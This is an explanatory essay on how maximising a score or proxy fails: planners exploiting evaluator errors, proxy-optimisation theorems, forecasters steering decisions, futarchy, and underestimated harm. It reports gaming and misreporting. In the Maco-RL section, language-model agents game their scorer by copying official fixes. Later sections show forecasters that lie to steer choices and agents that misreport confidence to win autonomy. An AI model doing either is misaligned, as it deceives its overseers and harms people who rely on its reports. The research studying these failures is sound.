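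In one of Turner's examples, a seemingly very good evaluator scores each plan by simulating people with enhanced abilities, who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds the plan would produce in the next century and then write down a number. But these judges have to study the plan, and Turner argues that among so many plans, some long sequence of commands would impair everyone who examined it, so that they stopped early and wrote down a huge number. The agent would choose that plan even if it produced no diamonds. It wouldn't have to tamper with any physical equipment, because the judges exist only in the calculation that scores the plans.

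Simpler goals don't seem to help. Turner thinks it would be just as hard to build a safe evaluator for planting flowers or petting dogs, because the agent would still be looking for whatever made the evaluator return a high number. He later clarified that he didn't object to using evaluators in general. For example, it isn't dangerous for someone to think of five ways to spend the day with their brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. It becomes dangerous when the score is the main or only thing the agent is trying to increase.

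### A planner that does worse the longer it searches

Tian and colleagues tested something close to this in systems that explicitly search over plans. In one task, called Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms to reach a position shown in a picture. A learned world model predicts where each sequence of actions would lead, and the sequence with the smallest predicted distance from the goal gets the best score.

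The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. It normally does this 30 times. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round, on 148 problems:

| Rounds of search | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the results got worse. The planner found a working plan for 122 problems at some point, but its final plan, after 30 rounds, failed on 64 of them. Wherever the researchers could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing one.

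The planner examined only 9,000 sequences per problem, but fitting each new set of proposals to the highest-scoring previous ones was enough to lead it towards the model's mistakes, so an agent can fail this way without searching every plan. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. On Wall, part of the cause was that the recorded positions in the training data didn't match the pictures.

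Keeping every action within the range seen in training reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In that task, the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

A different check worked better. The researchers trained a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the combined movement of the actions between them. They then penalised plans whose actions didn't match this estimate. With this penalty, the planner solved 76% of the Wall problems after 30 rounds, compared with 39% without it.

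### Caring about diamonds instead of the score

Turner believes designers can avoid the problem without building ever better evaluators. He compares two hypothetical children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. As he gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates him more highly when he is near the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher and less time working. Eventually he looks for any strange behaviour that would make his model of her return an enormous rating. The other child simply wants to work hard, so he has no reason to choose a plan that would fool his mother, or himself, into thinking he was working.

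The second child still compares plans and can still make mistakes. But he is looking for a good plan rather than for whatever would produce the highest evaluation, and a high evaluation is a by-product of finding one. Turner describes values as things that influence decisions in particular situations. A person who likes sweets has many small habits of noticing and pursuing them, and would still like sweets after losing a few of those habits. On this view, no part of the person has to correctly score every conceivable plan involving sweets.

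Turner also sketched how such an agent could plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes, and adopts the first that it expects to lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't think of an improvement. Tian and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their planner also improved its plans step by step and still ended up exploiting the model's errors. Unlike that planner, Turner's agent is supposed to predict that some lines of thought would mislead it and avoid them, but his sketch leaves out most of how it would do this.

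### Competition from agents that search harder

Critics of the argument worried that non-maximising agents would lose to maximisers. If two agents start with equal resources and abilities, the one that considers more plans should find better ones, so developers would have a reason to build maximisers anyway.

Turner replied that the reverse is true, because an agent that considers every plan spends effort finding the ones that would fool it, and then more effort defending itself against them. The Wall results support him in one respect, since the planner that searched for 60 rounds used more computation than the one that stopped after 11 and solved half as many problems. But with the penalty, the planner did better after 30 rounds than the original planner did at its best, so extra search helped once the evaluator was harder to exploit. Competition would therefore favour searching as much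 as possible while the evaluator remains reliable, rather than maximising blindly, and developers who overestimated their evaluator would search too much.

An agent could also start out cautious and become a maximiser. Getting smarter seems to involve considering more options, which could bring the problem back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that leaves it deluded and without diamonds. A critic pointed out that people already plan in roughly the way he recommends, yet regularly fall for scams, cults and mistaken ideologies, including some they come up with themselves. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across harmful ideas at least as often. Turner accepted that such ideas may be more common than he had thought, but maintained that an agent that sometimes comes across them is in much less danger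 than one that looks for them.

### An agent that examines its own way of planning

Another reply is that a capable agent would foresee the danger. A simple argmax agent predicts what would happen if it carried out each plan. A more reflective agent would also predict what would happen if it chose its plans by a given method. It could then work out that scoring every possible plan and taking the highest would probably give it a plan that fooled its evaluator, and it would choose another method. On this view, exhaustive search is dangerous, as Turner says, but intelligent agents would avoid it without special help from a designer.

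This works only if the agent treats its evaluation as an estimate of something else. If an agent's goal is the score itself, it has no reason to treat a high score as a mistake. One critic gave the example of AIXI, whose reward comes from outside. AIXI wouldn't do better by its own standards if it stopped maximising that reward. A designer can't count on such an agent to change its method just because it is intelligent.

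Even an agent that cares about diamonds may find it hard to tell when it is fooling itself. The same critic imagined an agent that runs many diamond factories and discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. The agent isn't sure how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. At that scale, even a tiny gain in efficiency is worth having, so its ordinary search for efficiency keeps leading it to borderline cases like this one, much as a search for high scores leads to plans that an evaluator may misjudge.

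An agent trained to care about diamonds might also learn the wrong goal. During training, a person might reward it for a picture of diamonds that they mistook for real ones, or for making "pretty, transparent rocks". It could then end up wanting pictures or filling the world with clear quartz, and by its own values this wouldn't be a mistake. Turner responds that values don't have to be exactly right. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became far more intelligent, whereas an agent that wanted high evaluations of diamonds wouldn't.

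That comparison is convincing for small differences in taste, but it doesn't show that training would produce only small differences. Turner accepts that a capable agent with bad values would be deadly. One of his defenders argued that every design risks instilling the wrong goal, and that maximising a score adds a further problem. This seems the most defensible version of the claim, because it gives designers a reason to avoid maximising a score without implying that the alternative is safe.

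### Refusing to judge a plan

The judges in Turner's example could also be more careful. One critic said that in their position he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would return an error instead of a score.

Turner answered that the procedure as a whole still turns plans into scores, so it will fail unless it is perfectly robust. That requirement is too strict, because the procedure only needs to be robust enough that the agent can't find a plan that exploits it. Still, if the judges decide whether to refuse a plan before learning anything about it, they have to accept all plans or refuse them all. To refuse only the dangerous ones, they need some way to screen plans, and the agent's search will favour harmful plans that pass the screening.

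No search could exploit a very strict screen, such as an evaluator that gives a score of 1 to one plan the designer already understands and 0 to every other plan. But the designer would learn nothing from the agent. Turner's claim is about agents meant to find good plans that their designers couldn't have specified.

Tian and colleagues' results give some idea of what lies between these extremes. Their world model's own predictions couldn't have been used to rule out the bad plans. On the Wall task, its predicted cost was hardly better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from plans that worked, and none of the standard measures of how unusual a prediction looks did much better. The penalty for mismatched actions was effective even though the planner was also searching for plans that kept the penalty low. But it still left about a quarter of the problems unsolved, and these are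 small tasks with nobody to manipulate.

Critics also pointed out that people who fund charities judge many proposals written to persuade them, and respond by checking the proposals more carefully rather than giving up on funding. Turner agreed that funders should do this, since the applicants exist regardless of what funders want. But the designer of an AI system can choose not to build the part that tries to fool the evaluator.

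### When maximising a proxy does harm

An evaluator can be wrong about a plan's outcome, as the world models were. It can also predict the outcome correctly but misjudge how good it is. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines the second kind of error using Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model. In this model, the world has several features that are good to have more of, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent maximises a proxy, a simpler measure that leaves out some of the features.

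In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources allow only combinations with

$$2^x + 2^y \leq 20.$$

The proxy counts only happiness. If the world starts with 3 of each, an agent that steadily increases happiness could take the following path:

| Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
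| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, so the world improves. After that, it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty, and it gives up more and more beauty for smaller and smaller gains. The best available state has 3.32 happiness and 3.32 beauty and is worth 6.64.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy always drives the features it leaves out to their lowest possible values. Suppose the proxy measures happiness but not beauty. If any beauty remained, the agent could give up a little of it and use the resources for more happiness, so the proxy wouldn't be at its maximum.

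This doesn't prove that the agent does harm, since the gain in happiness might be worth the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a further condition, but Neth objects that it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough. Their condition also excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get. Neth's own condition is that some neglected feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then leave the world worse off. The condition holds in the example, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. If the world started with 2 of each, worth only 4, the condition would fail, and maximising happiness alone would improve the world slightly.

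The theorem describes where the process ends, so a designer can't use it to work out how soon the harm begins. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be difficult to judge, because harm may be delayed or may have some other cause. On the Wall task, the researchers knew that stopping at 11 rounds was best only because they had tested the plans in a simulator.

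In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. Their agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. They compare this agent with a robot that acts at random, which would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective would be far more dangerous, since it would rearrange the world into something nobody wanted.

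Marklund and colleagues consider a world in which doing nothing in particular is fairly safe, but almost any objective picked without regard to human wishes leads to disaster. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between these two cases. They prove that under these conditions, an agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof depends heavily on these conditions, and it also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy.

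### Exploiting a scorer without searching over plans

Language-model agents also learn to exploit the programs that score them. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training such agents with rewards for several kinds of task, describes models that found existing solutions instead of writing the code themselves. Some retrieved the official fix from a project's version history, and others recovered the target code from leftover build files and software caches. In one early training run, models did this in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These figures imply that an attempt that used an exploit was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The researchers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

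These agents needn't have compared all possible plans, or even had high scores as a goal. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so an agent that stumbles on an exploit will tend to repeat it. Turner explicitly excluded this process from his argument, which is about how a trained agent makes decisions, not how people grade it during training. The *Maco-RL* figures therefore show that optimising against a flawed scorer can produce exploitation, but they aren't evidence that the resulting agent uses argmax.

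They do matter for his alternative, because a designer who wants an agent to care about diamonds would probably also train it with rewards. If more than 40% of the rewarded attempts are exploits, the training strengthens something other than the intended skill, whether or not the agent searches for the plan with the highest score.

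## Forecasters who gain by steering the choice

The world models in Tian and colleagues' tests were not rewarded for influencing which plan the planner picked, and their mistakes were accidents of training. But a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may gain by deliberately giving an inaccurate forecast if its forecasts affect which action someone else takes.

People who reward forecasts usually use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a score. A common one is squared error. If the forecaster gives an event a probability $p$, its loss is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected loss is

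$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is 0 only when $p = q$, so a forecaster that knows $q$ does best by reporting it. A scoring rule is proper if no report scores better than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying $5 for every forecast, which is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate.

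The second term, $q(1-q)$, is the loss that even an honest forecaster expects. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest at even odds. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather can't change this term, but a forecaster that influences the event can reduce it by making the event more predictable.

### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose a decision maker asks how likely each of two actions is to succeed, takes the one with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast. Action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the forecaster expects a loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the decision maker takes B, which lowers the chance of success from 60% to 10% but also lowers the forecaster's expected loss to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for A is never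 tested because the decision maker doesn't take A.

Exaggerating B's chances would also get the decision maker to take B, but the forecaster would have to report more than 0.6 for an action that succeeds 10% of the time, and its expected loss would be at least 0.34. It therefore does better to understate the chances of the action it wants to avoid. An agent that never tries an action can keep a false belief about it by accident, but here the forecaster gains from the false belief.

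Asking about each action separately was supposed to solve an older problem, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it, so no single forecast for them is accurate. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected score, but with that forecast they don't get the extra care.

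If the hospital instead asks for separate forecasts with and without extra care, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting 90% without care and falsely reporting more than 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 instead of 0.16. Hudson's worst case is a powerful AI forecaster that makes the world more predictable in ways that harm people, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

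### Why another scoring rule doesn't help

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem extends beyond squared error. In Hudson's summary, if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that it takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a forecast of 90% success followed by a success gets the same score as a forecast of 90% failure followed by a failure.

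With two outcomes, the expected score of an honest forecast under any strictly proper scoring rule is a strictly convex function of the true probability. If the rule is also symmetric, this score is lowest at 50%. A forecaster therefore expects a better score from an action that succeeds 10% of the time than from one that succeeds 50% of the time, and can get the 10% action chosen by reporting less than 10% for the other.

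An asymmetric rule can avoid this by rewarding success. Suppose the forecaster receives a bonus of 1 whenever the chosen action succeeds, minus its squared error. An honest forecast then scores $q - q(1-q) = q^2$ on average, which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The forecaster now does best when the decision maker takes A and its forecast for A is accurate. It can still report any probability for B that doesn't make B look better than A.

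Chen and colleagues go further and have the expert simply recommend an action. For instance, a company deciding between solar and wind power could offer the expert a share of the profits. They show that a suitable payment exists for any decision maker that maximises expected value, but their method works only when there is a single expert.

The drawback is that the decision maker has to specify how good each outcome is. Hudson considers this a serious obstacle for AI systems, because people find it hard to state everything they value, and because the outcome might change what they value or their ability to report it. A designer may have wanted the system only to make forecasts so that it would not have a goal, but rewarding it for success gives it one. If the measure of success is a proxy, the system gains from whatever raises the proxy.

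### Random choices and reweighted scores

Chen and colleagues characterise the alternative, in which the decision maker keeps a rule that rewards only accuracy but sometimes takes actions that look worse. Its policy must give every action some positive probability (full support). Otherwise, two experts could disagree only about an action that the decision maker never takes. Any given report would then earn both experts the same expected score, so the rule couldn't make both of them honest.

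Randomising isn't enough by itself, because the forecaster still cares more about the actions that the decision maker is likely to take. The decision maker also has to divide each score by the probability with which it took the action. If $R(a)$ is that probability and $S(p_a, o)$ is the ordinary score for forecast $p_a$ and outcome $o$, the forecaster receives

$$\frac{S(p_a, o)}{R(a)}.$$

On average, the probabilities cancel, so the forecaster is in the same position as if the decision maker had tested every action once. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to questions that were unlikely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

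The table shows the forecaster's expected loss in the example with A and B. The random policy takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

| Policy and scoring | Honest forecasts | Reporting 0.05 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast, ordinary score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Random, ordinary score | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Random, score divided by probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

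Only the last scheme penalizes the lie, but it requires the decision maker to take B 10% of the time, even after learning that B usually fails. The decision maker can make this probability as small as it likes, but not 0. If B would kill a patient or start a war, the decision maker shouldn't take it at any appreciable rate, and forecasters may not believe that it would. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Small probabilities also make the scores erratic. If the probability is one in a million, the forecaster's loss is multiplied by a million when the decision maker takes the action, so a system that learns from its scores would need an enormous amount of data.

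### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's alternative lets the decision maker take the best action every time. It uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to 0. If a forecaster steers the decision towards a more predictable action, its rivals' scores improve as much as its own, so it gains nothing.

Suppose two forecasters both report 0.05 for A, so the decision maker takes B and each forecaster gets 0. If one of them switches to the true value of 0.6, the decision maker takes A, and the honest forecaster's expected loss is lower than its rival's by $(0.6 - 0.05)^2 = 0.3025$. The shared lie is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. This result depends on the decision maker using the most favourable forecast for each action, which lets a single honest forecaster get an action chosen even when the others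 report too low a value for it. If a forecaster exaggerates the value of an action and gets it chosen, a rival can gain by reporting the truth about it.

Hudson's main theorem shows that, for any number of actions and forecasters, honesty is an equilibrium under a strictly proper symmetric score made zero-sum in this way. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. The forecasts for that action are honest, but those for the other actions may not be, although a very large error can let a rival profit by getting that action chosen. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so designers can't expect the incentive to arise by accident.

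With two forecasters, the decision maker can average their forecasts instead, if its preferences satisfy a standard condition. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. A third rule is to take an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. In theory this makes them honest about every action, but even slight noise in the forecasts would create disagreements about all the actions and make the choice arbitrary.

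The decision maker can also get honest forecasts for some untaken actions by randomising among only those actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this doesn't require it to risk taking a catastrophic action.

The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again gain by steering the choice. Suppose both forecasters know that A succeeds with probability 0.6, but only the first knows that B succeeds with probability 0.4, while the second sincerely reports 0.1. If the first is honest, the decision maker takes A and both get 0. If the first reports 0.61 for B, the decision maker takes B, the worse action. The first forecaster is then off by 0.21 and the second by 0.3, so the first gains 0.3² − 0.21² ≈ 0.046 on average. Hudson calls for theoretical work on forecasters with different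 information, but thinks the problem is less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model.

Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks, with eight actions and eight outcomes. The networks' training took account of how their forecasts changed the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. With competition, accuracy and utility kept rising. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. It worked best when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off, which made the forecasts differ slightly.

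These results come from a toy environment, as Hudson acknowledges. The simulated decision maker also chose at random, favouring actions with higher expected utility, so the main experiments didn't test a strict argmax. In a further check, the decision maker chose only among actions with above-median expected utility, and the results were similar.

### Markets that choose policies

A prediction market can combine the forecasts of many people. In one common design, each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and later receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. Traders forecast the outcome of each option, the decision maker picks the one with the best forecast, and the bets on the other options are void. Hanson calls this method "futarchy" when governments use it. Citizens vote on what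 they want, and markets determine which policies would achieve it.

Chen and colleagues show how the last trader can profit by steering such a market. The market gives solar power a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind power a 2/5 chance. The trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company wrongly picks solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

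A separate objection is that void bets measure correlation, not causation. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), imagines that Tesla's board is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk, and that firing him would slightly raise the share price. Suppose traders suspect that the board's chair would fire him only because she hates him, and that her hatred might also lead her to wreck the company. They will then forecast a low price if he is fired. EDT makes the same mistake in the cosmic-ray example. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with pointing out in 2017 that futarchy implements EDT.

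Letting the market make the decision would remove the influence of the chair's motives, but Dynomight argues that the prices can still mislead. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth nearly $1 to them, because it pays out if B always lands heads and they get a refund if it doesn't. They therefore pay more for B, even though they think it is less likely than A to land heads.

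Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market and promised to reveal B's nature a day before it closed. The newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price rose to about 90%, but by the time the market closed, traders knew which kind of coin B was and the prices were right. The post calls the set-up artificial because real traders rarely know the exact odds or expect someone to reveal the answer just before the decision. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which markets chose the moves and won 4–3, which is weak evidence because random moves would win about half of such matches.

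One commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the distortion can't change the decision. A trader can safely overpay for B only while B is unlikely to win, and whoever pushes its price above A's should personally believe that B is better. This seems right if no more information can arrive before the decision, but a variant by Dynomight shows what happens if it can. Each day, there is a 1/30 chance that the market closes and a 1/30 chance that the organiser reveals B's nature, so either is equally likely to come first. Let $q$ be the chance that B always lands heads and $x$ the price of its contract. If B has the higher price when the market closes, buyers break even when

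$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q - x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(1 - x) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

With $q = 0.59$, the price is about 74 cents. Even with $q = 0.45$ it is 62 cents, which is more than A's 60. A trader who thinks B has only a 45% chance of landing heads can therefore profit by pushing its price just above A's. If the market then closes before the organiser reveals anything, the organiser flips the worse coin.

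Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepts that prices are biased in both of Dynomight's cases, but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides, which he considers avoidable. He suggests letting people with inside information trade and announcing each decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each possible decision time. His post *Decision Selection Bias* also suggests making some decisions at random. For example, an official could roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Prices conditional on a double one would then reflect the policy's effects.

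Dynomight also gives a proof that no payout rule makes traders bid their true beliefs if the market refunds all bets below some price. As in Chen and colleagues' argument for full support, payouts can't depend on what would have happened if the bets had gone ahead. Another commenter replied that futarchy only needs to rank the best option first, not get every price right. That is a fair limit on the theorem, but the 45% coin example shows that the ranking can be wrong too.

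Hanson's remedies deal with information that arrives late, but they don't address traders who steer the decision. In the example with solar and wind power, the company decides immediately after the last trade, and the last trader still gains by lying. Competition helps, because a later trader who knew wind's true chances could profit by correcting the lie, but someone always trades last. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes basing real decisions on such markets as a hard problem.

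### A predictor inside the agent

An agent that learns a model of the world and takes the action with the highest predicted value contains both a forecaster and a decision maker. Whether the model learns to steer the agent depends on the model's training. If training treats each action as given and only adjusts the model to predict what followed, it doesn't reward the model for influencing the choice.

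Hudson lists several ways steering could develop anyway. The model might search for forecasts it expects to score well. Developers might train many models and keep the ones with the best record, which favours models whose agents happened to take predictable actions. A model trained on historical data might also carry over a tendency to seek high scores into a setting where it can influence the outcome. In these cases, the designer could score the model against a copy of itself. If the model chooses its forecasts strategically, this relies on the copies not coordinating towards some other goal.

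*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses a related conflict, in which an agent reports its confidence and the report determines how much it may do without approval. The agent receives an accuracy score for its report on every task, but it also gains from being allowed to act, so it has a reason to misreport its confidence.

In the five-and-ten problem, falsely predicting $0 for the ten doesn't change a model's score, because the model could perfectly predict the result of taking either bill. Suppose an envelope that is equally likely to hold $20 or nothing replaces the ten. If the model predicts the envelope's average value, $10, the agent takes the envelope and the model's squared error is 100 either way. If the model predicts $0 instead, the agent takes the five and the model's error is 0.

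## Whether the failures carry over to minimising and to other decision problems

Some agents try to keep something bad as low as possible. A shipping firm looks for the cheapest route, and a cautious machine might take the action with the lowest predicted harm. This is the same kind of rule with the sign changed, because for any quantity $f$,

$$\underset{a}{\arg\min}\; f(a) = \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; (-f(a)).$$

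An agent that minimises cost acts like one that maximises the negative of cost. Every failure of a maximiser therefore also occurs in a minimiser whose costs are the negatives of the maximiser's payoffs. Discussions of self-prediction usually concern maximisers, so readers have to derive the cost versions from the definitions.

### The five-and-ten problem with costs

Suppose an agent must pay either a $5 fee or a $10 fee and wants to pay as little as possible. Let $C()$ be the program that contains the agent and returns the cost. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I pay the ten, the cost is $x$, and if I pay the five, the cost is $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is smaller than $y$, it pays the ten. Otherwise it pays the five by default. Let $S$ be the sentence

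$$(A()=10 \rightarrow C()=10) \text{ and } (A()=5 \rightarrow C()=20).$$

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) proves $S$.
2. The agent finds the proof, compares 10 with 20, and pays the ten.
3. The cost is then 10, so the first half of $S$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't pay the five, so the second half is also true, because its first part is false.
5. A proof of $S$ would therefore make $S$ true, and PA can check this reasoning. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $S$.
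6. The agent finds the proof and pays $10.

The repairs also carry over to minimising. The chicken rule doesn't mention payoffs, so it stays the same. Testing the best outcome first now means testing the lowest cost first, so a program that counts up from 0 tests costs in the safe order, but not gains. A minimiser can start from the best possible amount, 0, even if costs are whole numbers with no upper limit, whereas a maximiser of unlimited gains has no best amount to start from.

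### Underestimated harm

The optimizer's curse also affects agents that minimise, by making them underestimate the harm of the action they pick. Suppose two actions would each do 10 units of harm, and the agent's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, and three-quarters of the time that estimate is 8. On average, it therefore expects to do 9 units of harm but does 10.

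This can undermine a safety limit, and the limit gets weaker as the agent gets more options. If a designer forbids any action with a predicted harm above 9, a single action of this kind passes by mistake half the time. If the agent has ten such actions with independent errors, at least one passes 99.9% of the time.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found this bias in systems that learn to earn rewards while keeping a cost below a limit. When such a system exceeds its limit, the learning algorithm changes the policy to lower the estimated cost, which favours actions whose costs it has underestimated. The researchers compared the cost estimates of two standard algorithms with the average real costs over 1,000 runs of the task. Both algorithms consistently underestimated costs in the environments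 tested.

Gao and colleagues argue that this can be worse than overestimating rewards, because an action that breaks the limit looks safe and the system picks it for its high reward. Their remedy stores the unsafe situations the system has encountered and raises the estimated cost of similar ones. In their experiments, this greatly reduced violations and earned about as much reward as other methods.

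The same bias affects planners that don't learn by trial and error. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) compares several ways of scheduling a hospital and finds that, with the model that minimised average cost, the real cost was sometimes more than double the predicted cost. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) reports that the bias in the estimated minimum shrinks steadily as the sample grows, but can still be significant in large samples. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) adds that the probability of some underestimate doesn't fall to 0, however large the sample.

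A planner can deliberately overestimate costs. According to *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020), a planner has to do this for the chance of an underestimate to shrink exponentially as data accumulate.

### Where the symmetry ends

Minimising a function is equivalent to maximising its negative, but if the rule changes and the payoffs keep their sign, the results can differ. Harm usually can't fall below zero but may have no upper limit, so real harms are not simply gains with the sign reversed.

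If neither a harm nor its estimate can be negative, an agent can underestimate the harm by at most its true size. The agent therefore can't underestimate the harm of a harmless action, but it can estimate the harm of a disaster as zero.

The floor can also protect a wide search. The diamond planner was vulnerable because its evaluator could score a worthless plan far above any good one. An evaluator of harm can't score any plan better than 0. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmless and correctly scored 0, while one in a trillion is disastrous but also scored 0. An agent that picks at random among the plans scored 0 has about a one-in-a-billion chance of picking a disastrous one.

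This protection can fail if the agent breaks ties by reward, because it may then favour the disastrous plans, as the systems that Gao and colleagues studied tend to do. It can also fail if every useful plan does at least a little harm, because the misjudged plans may then be the only useful ones that score 0.

The floor on costs gives no protection against spurious proofs, because these make the other option look worse. The false cost in the example had to be above 10, which is always possible when costs have no upper limit. An agent choosing between harms of 5 and 1,000,000 could choose the larger one because of a spurious proof that the other action would cause a harm of 2,000,000. A maximiser whose payoffs can't fall below 0 is safer in this respect, because a spurious proof can't make the alternative look worse than an option worth 0.

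Skewed errors affect the two rules differently. Suppose an action does 1,000 units of harm one time in 100 and none otherwise, so its expected harm is 10. An agent estimates the expected harm from 20 past cases and compares it with an action known to do 5 units of harm. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 cases did any harm. If so, the agent estimates the expected harm at 0 and takes the risky action.

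Now suppose the 1,000 units are a prize, the other action brings a sure gain of 5, and the agent maximises. It takes the sure gain 82% of the time and is not disappointed. The rest of the time it has seen at least one prize, so it values the gamble at 50 or more and is disappointed by at least 40 on average. The average disappointment across all cases is about 8.2 for both agents, but the minimiser makes a moderate error most of the time, whereas the maximiser occasionally makes a large one. The minimiser is also likely to discover its error only by causing a disaster.

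If a designer measures harm relative to inaction, inaction scores exactly 0 with no estimation error, and no other action can score lower. An agent that only minimises harm can then always do nothing, which avoids the optimizer's curse but makes the agent useless. Scoring inaction as harmless may also be wrong. If a patient will die without an operation, this score makes any risky operation look worse than letting the patient die. If the designer instead requires the agent to complete some task, the agent can no longer choose inaction and must again choose between actions using uncertain estimates of their harm.

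### Rules that combine a maximum and a minimum

Some agents make several estimates for each action, keep the lowest, and then take the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Keeping the lowest biases the estimates downward, and choosing the highest favours actions whose estimates are too high, so the two errors can cancel.

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, worked out the balance for $M$ actions with the same true value and $N$ estimates of each. They assumed that the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the average error in the final value is

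$$\tau\,(1 - 2t), \qquad t = \prod_{k=1}^{M} \frac{k}{k + 1/N}.$$

With ten actions and $\tau = 1$, the formula gives:

| Estimates per action | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | +0.46 |
| 3 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.40 |

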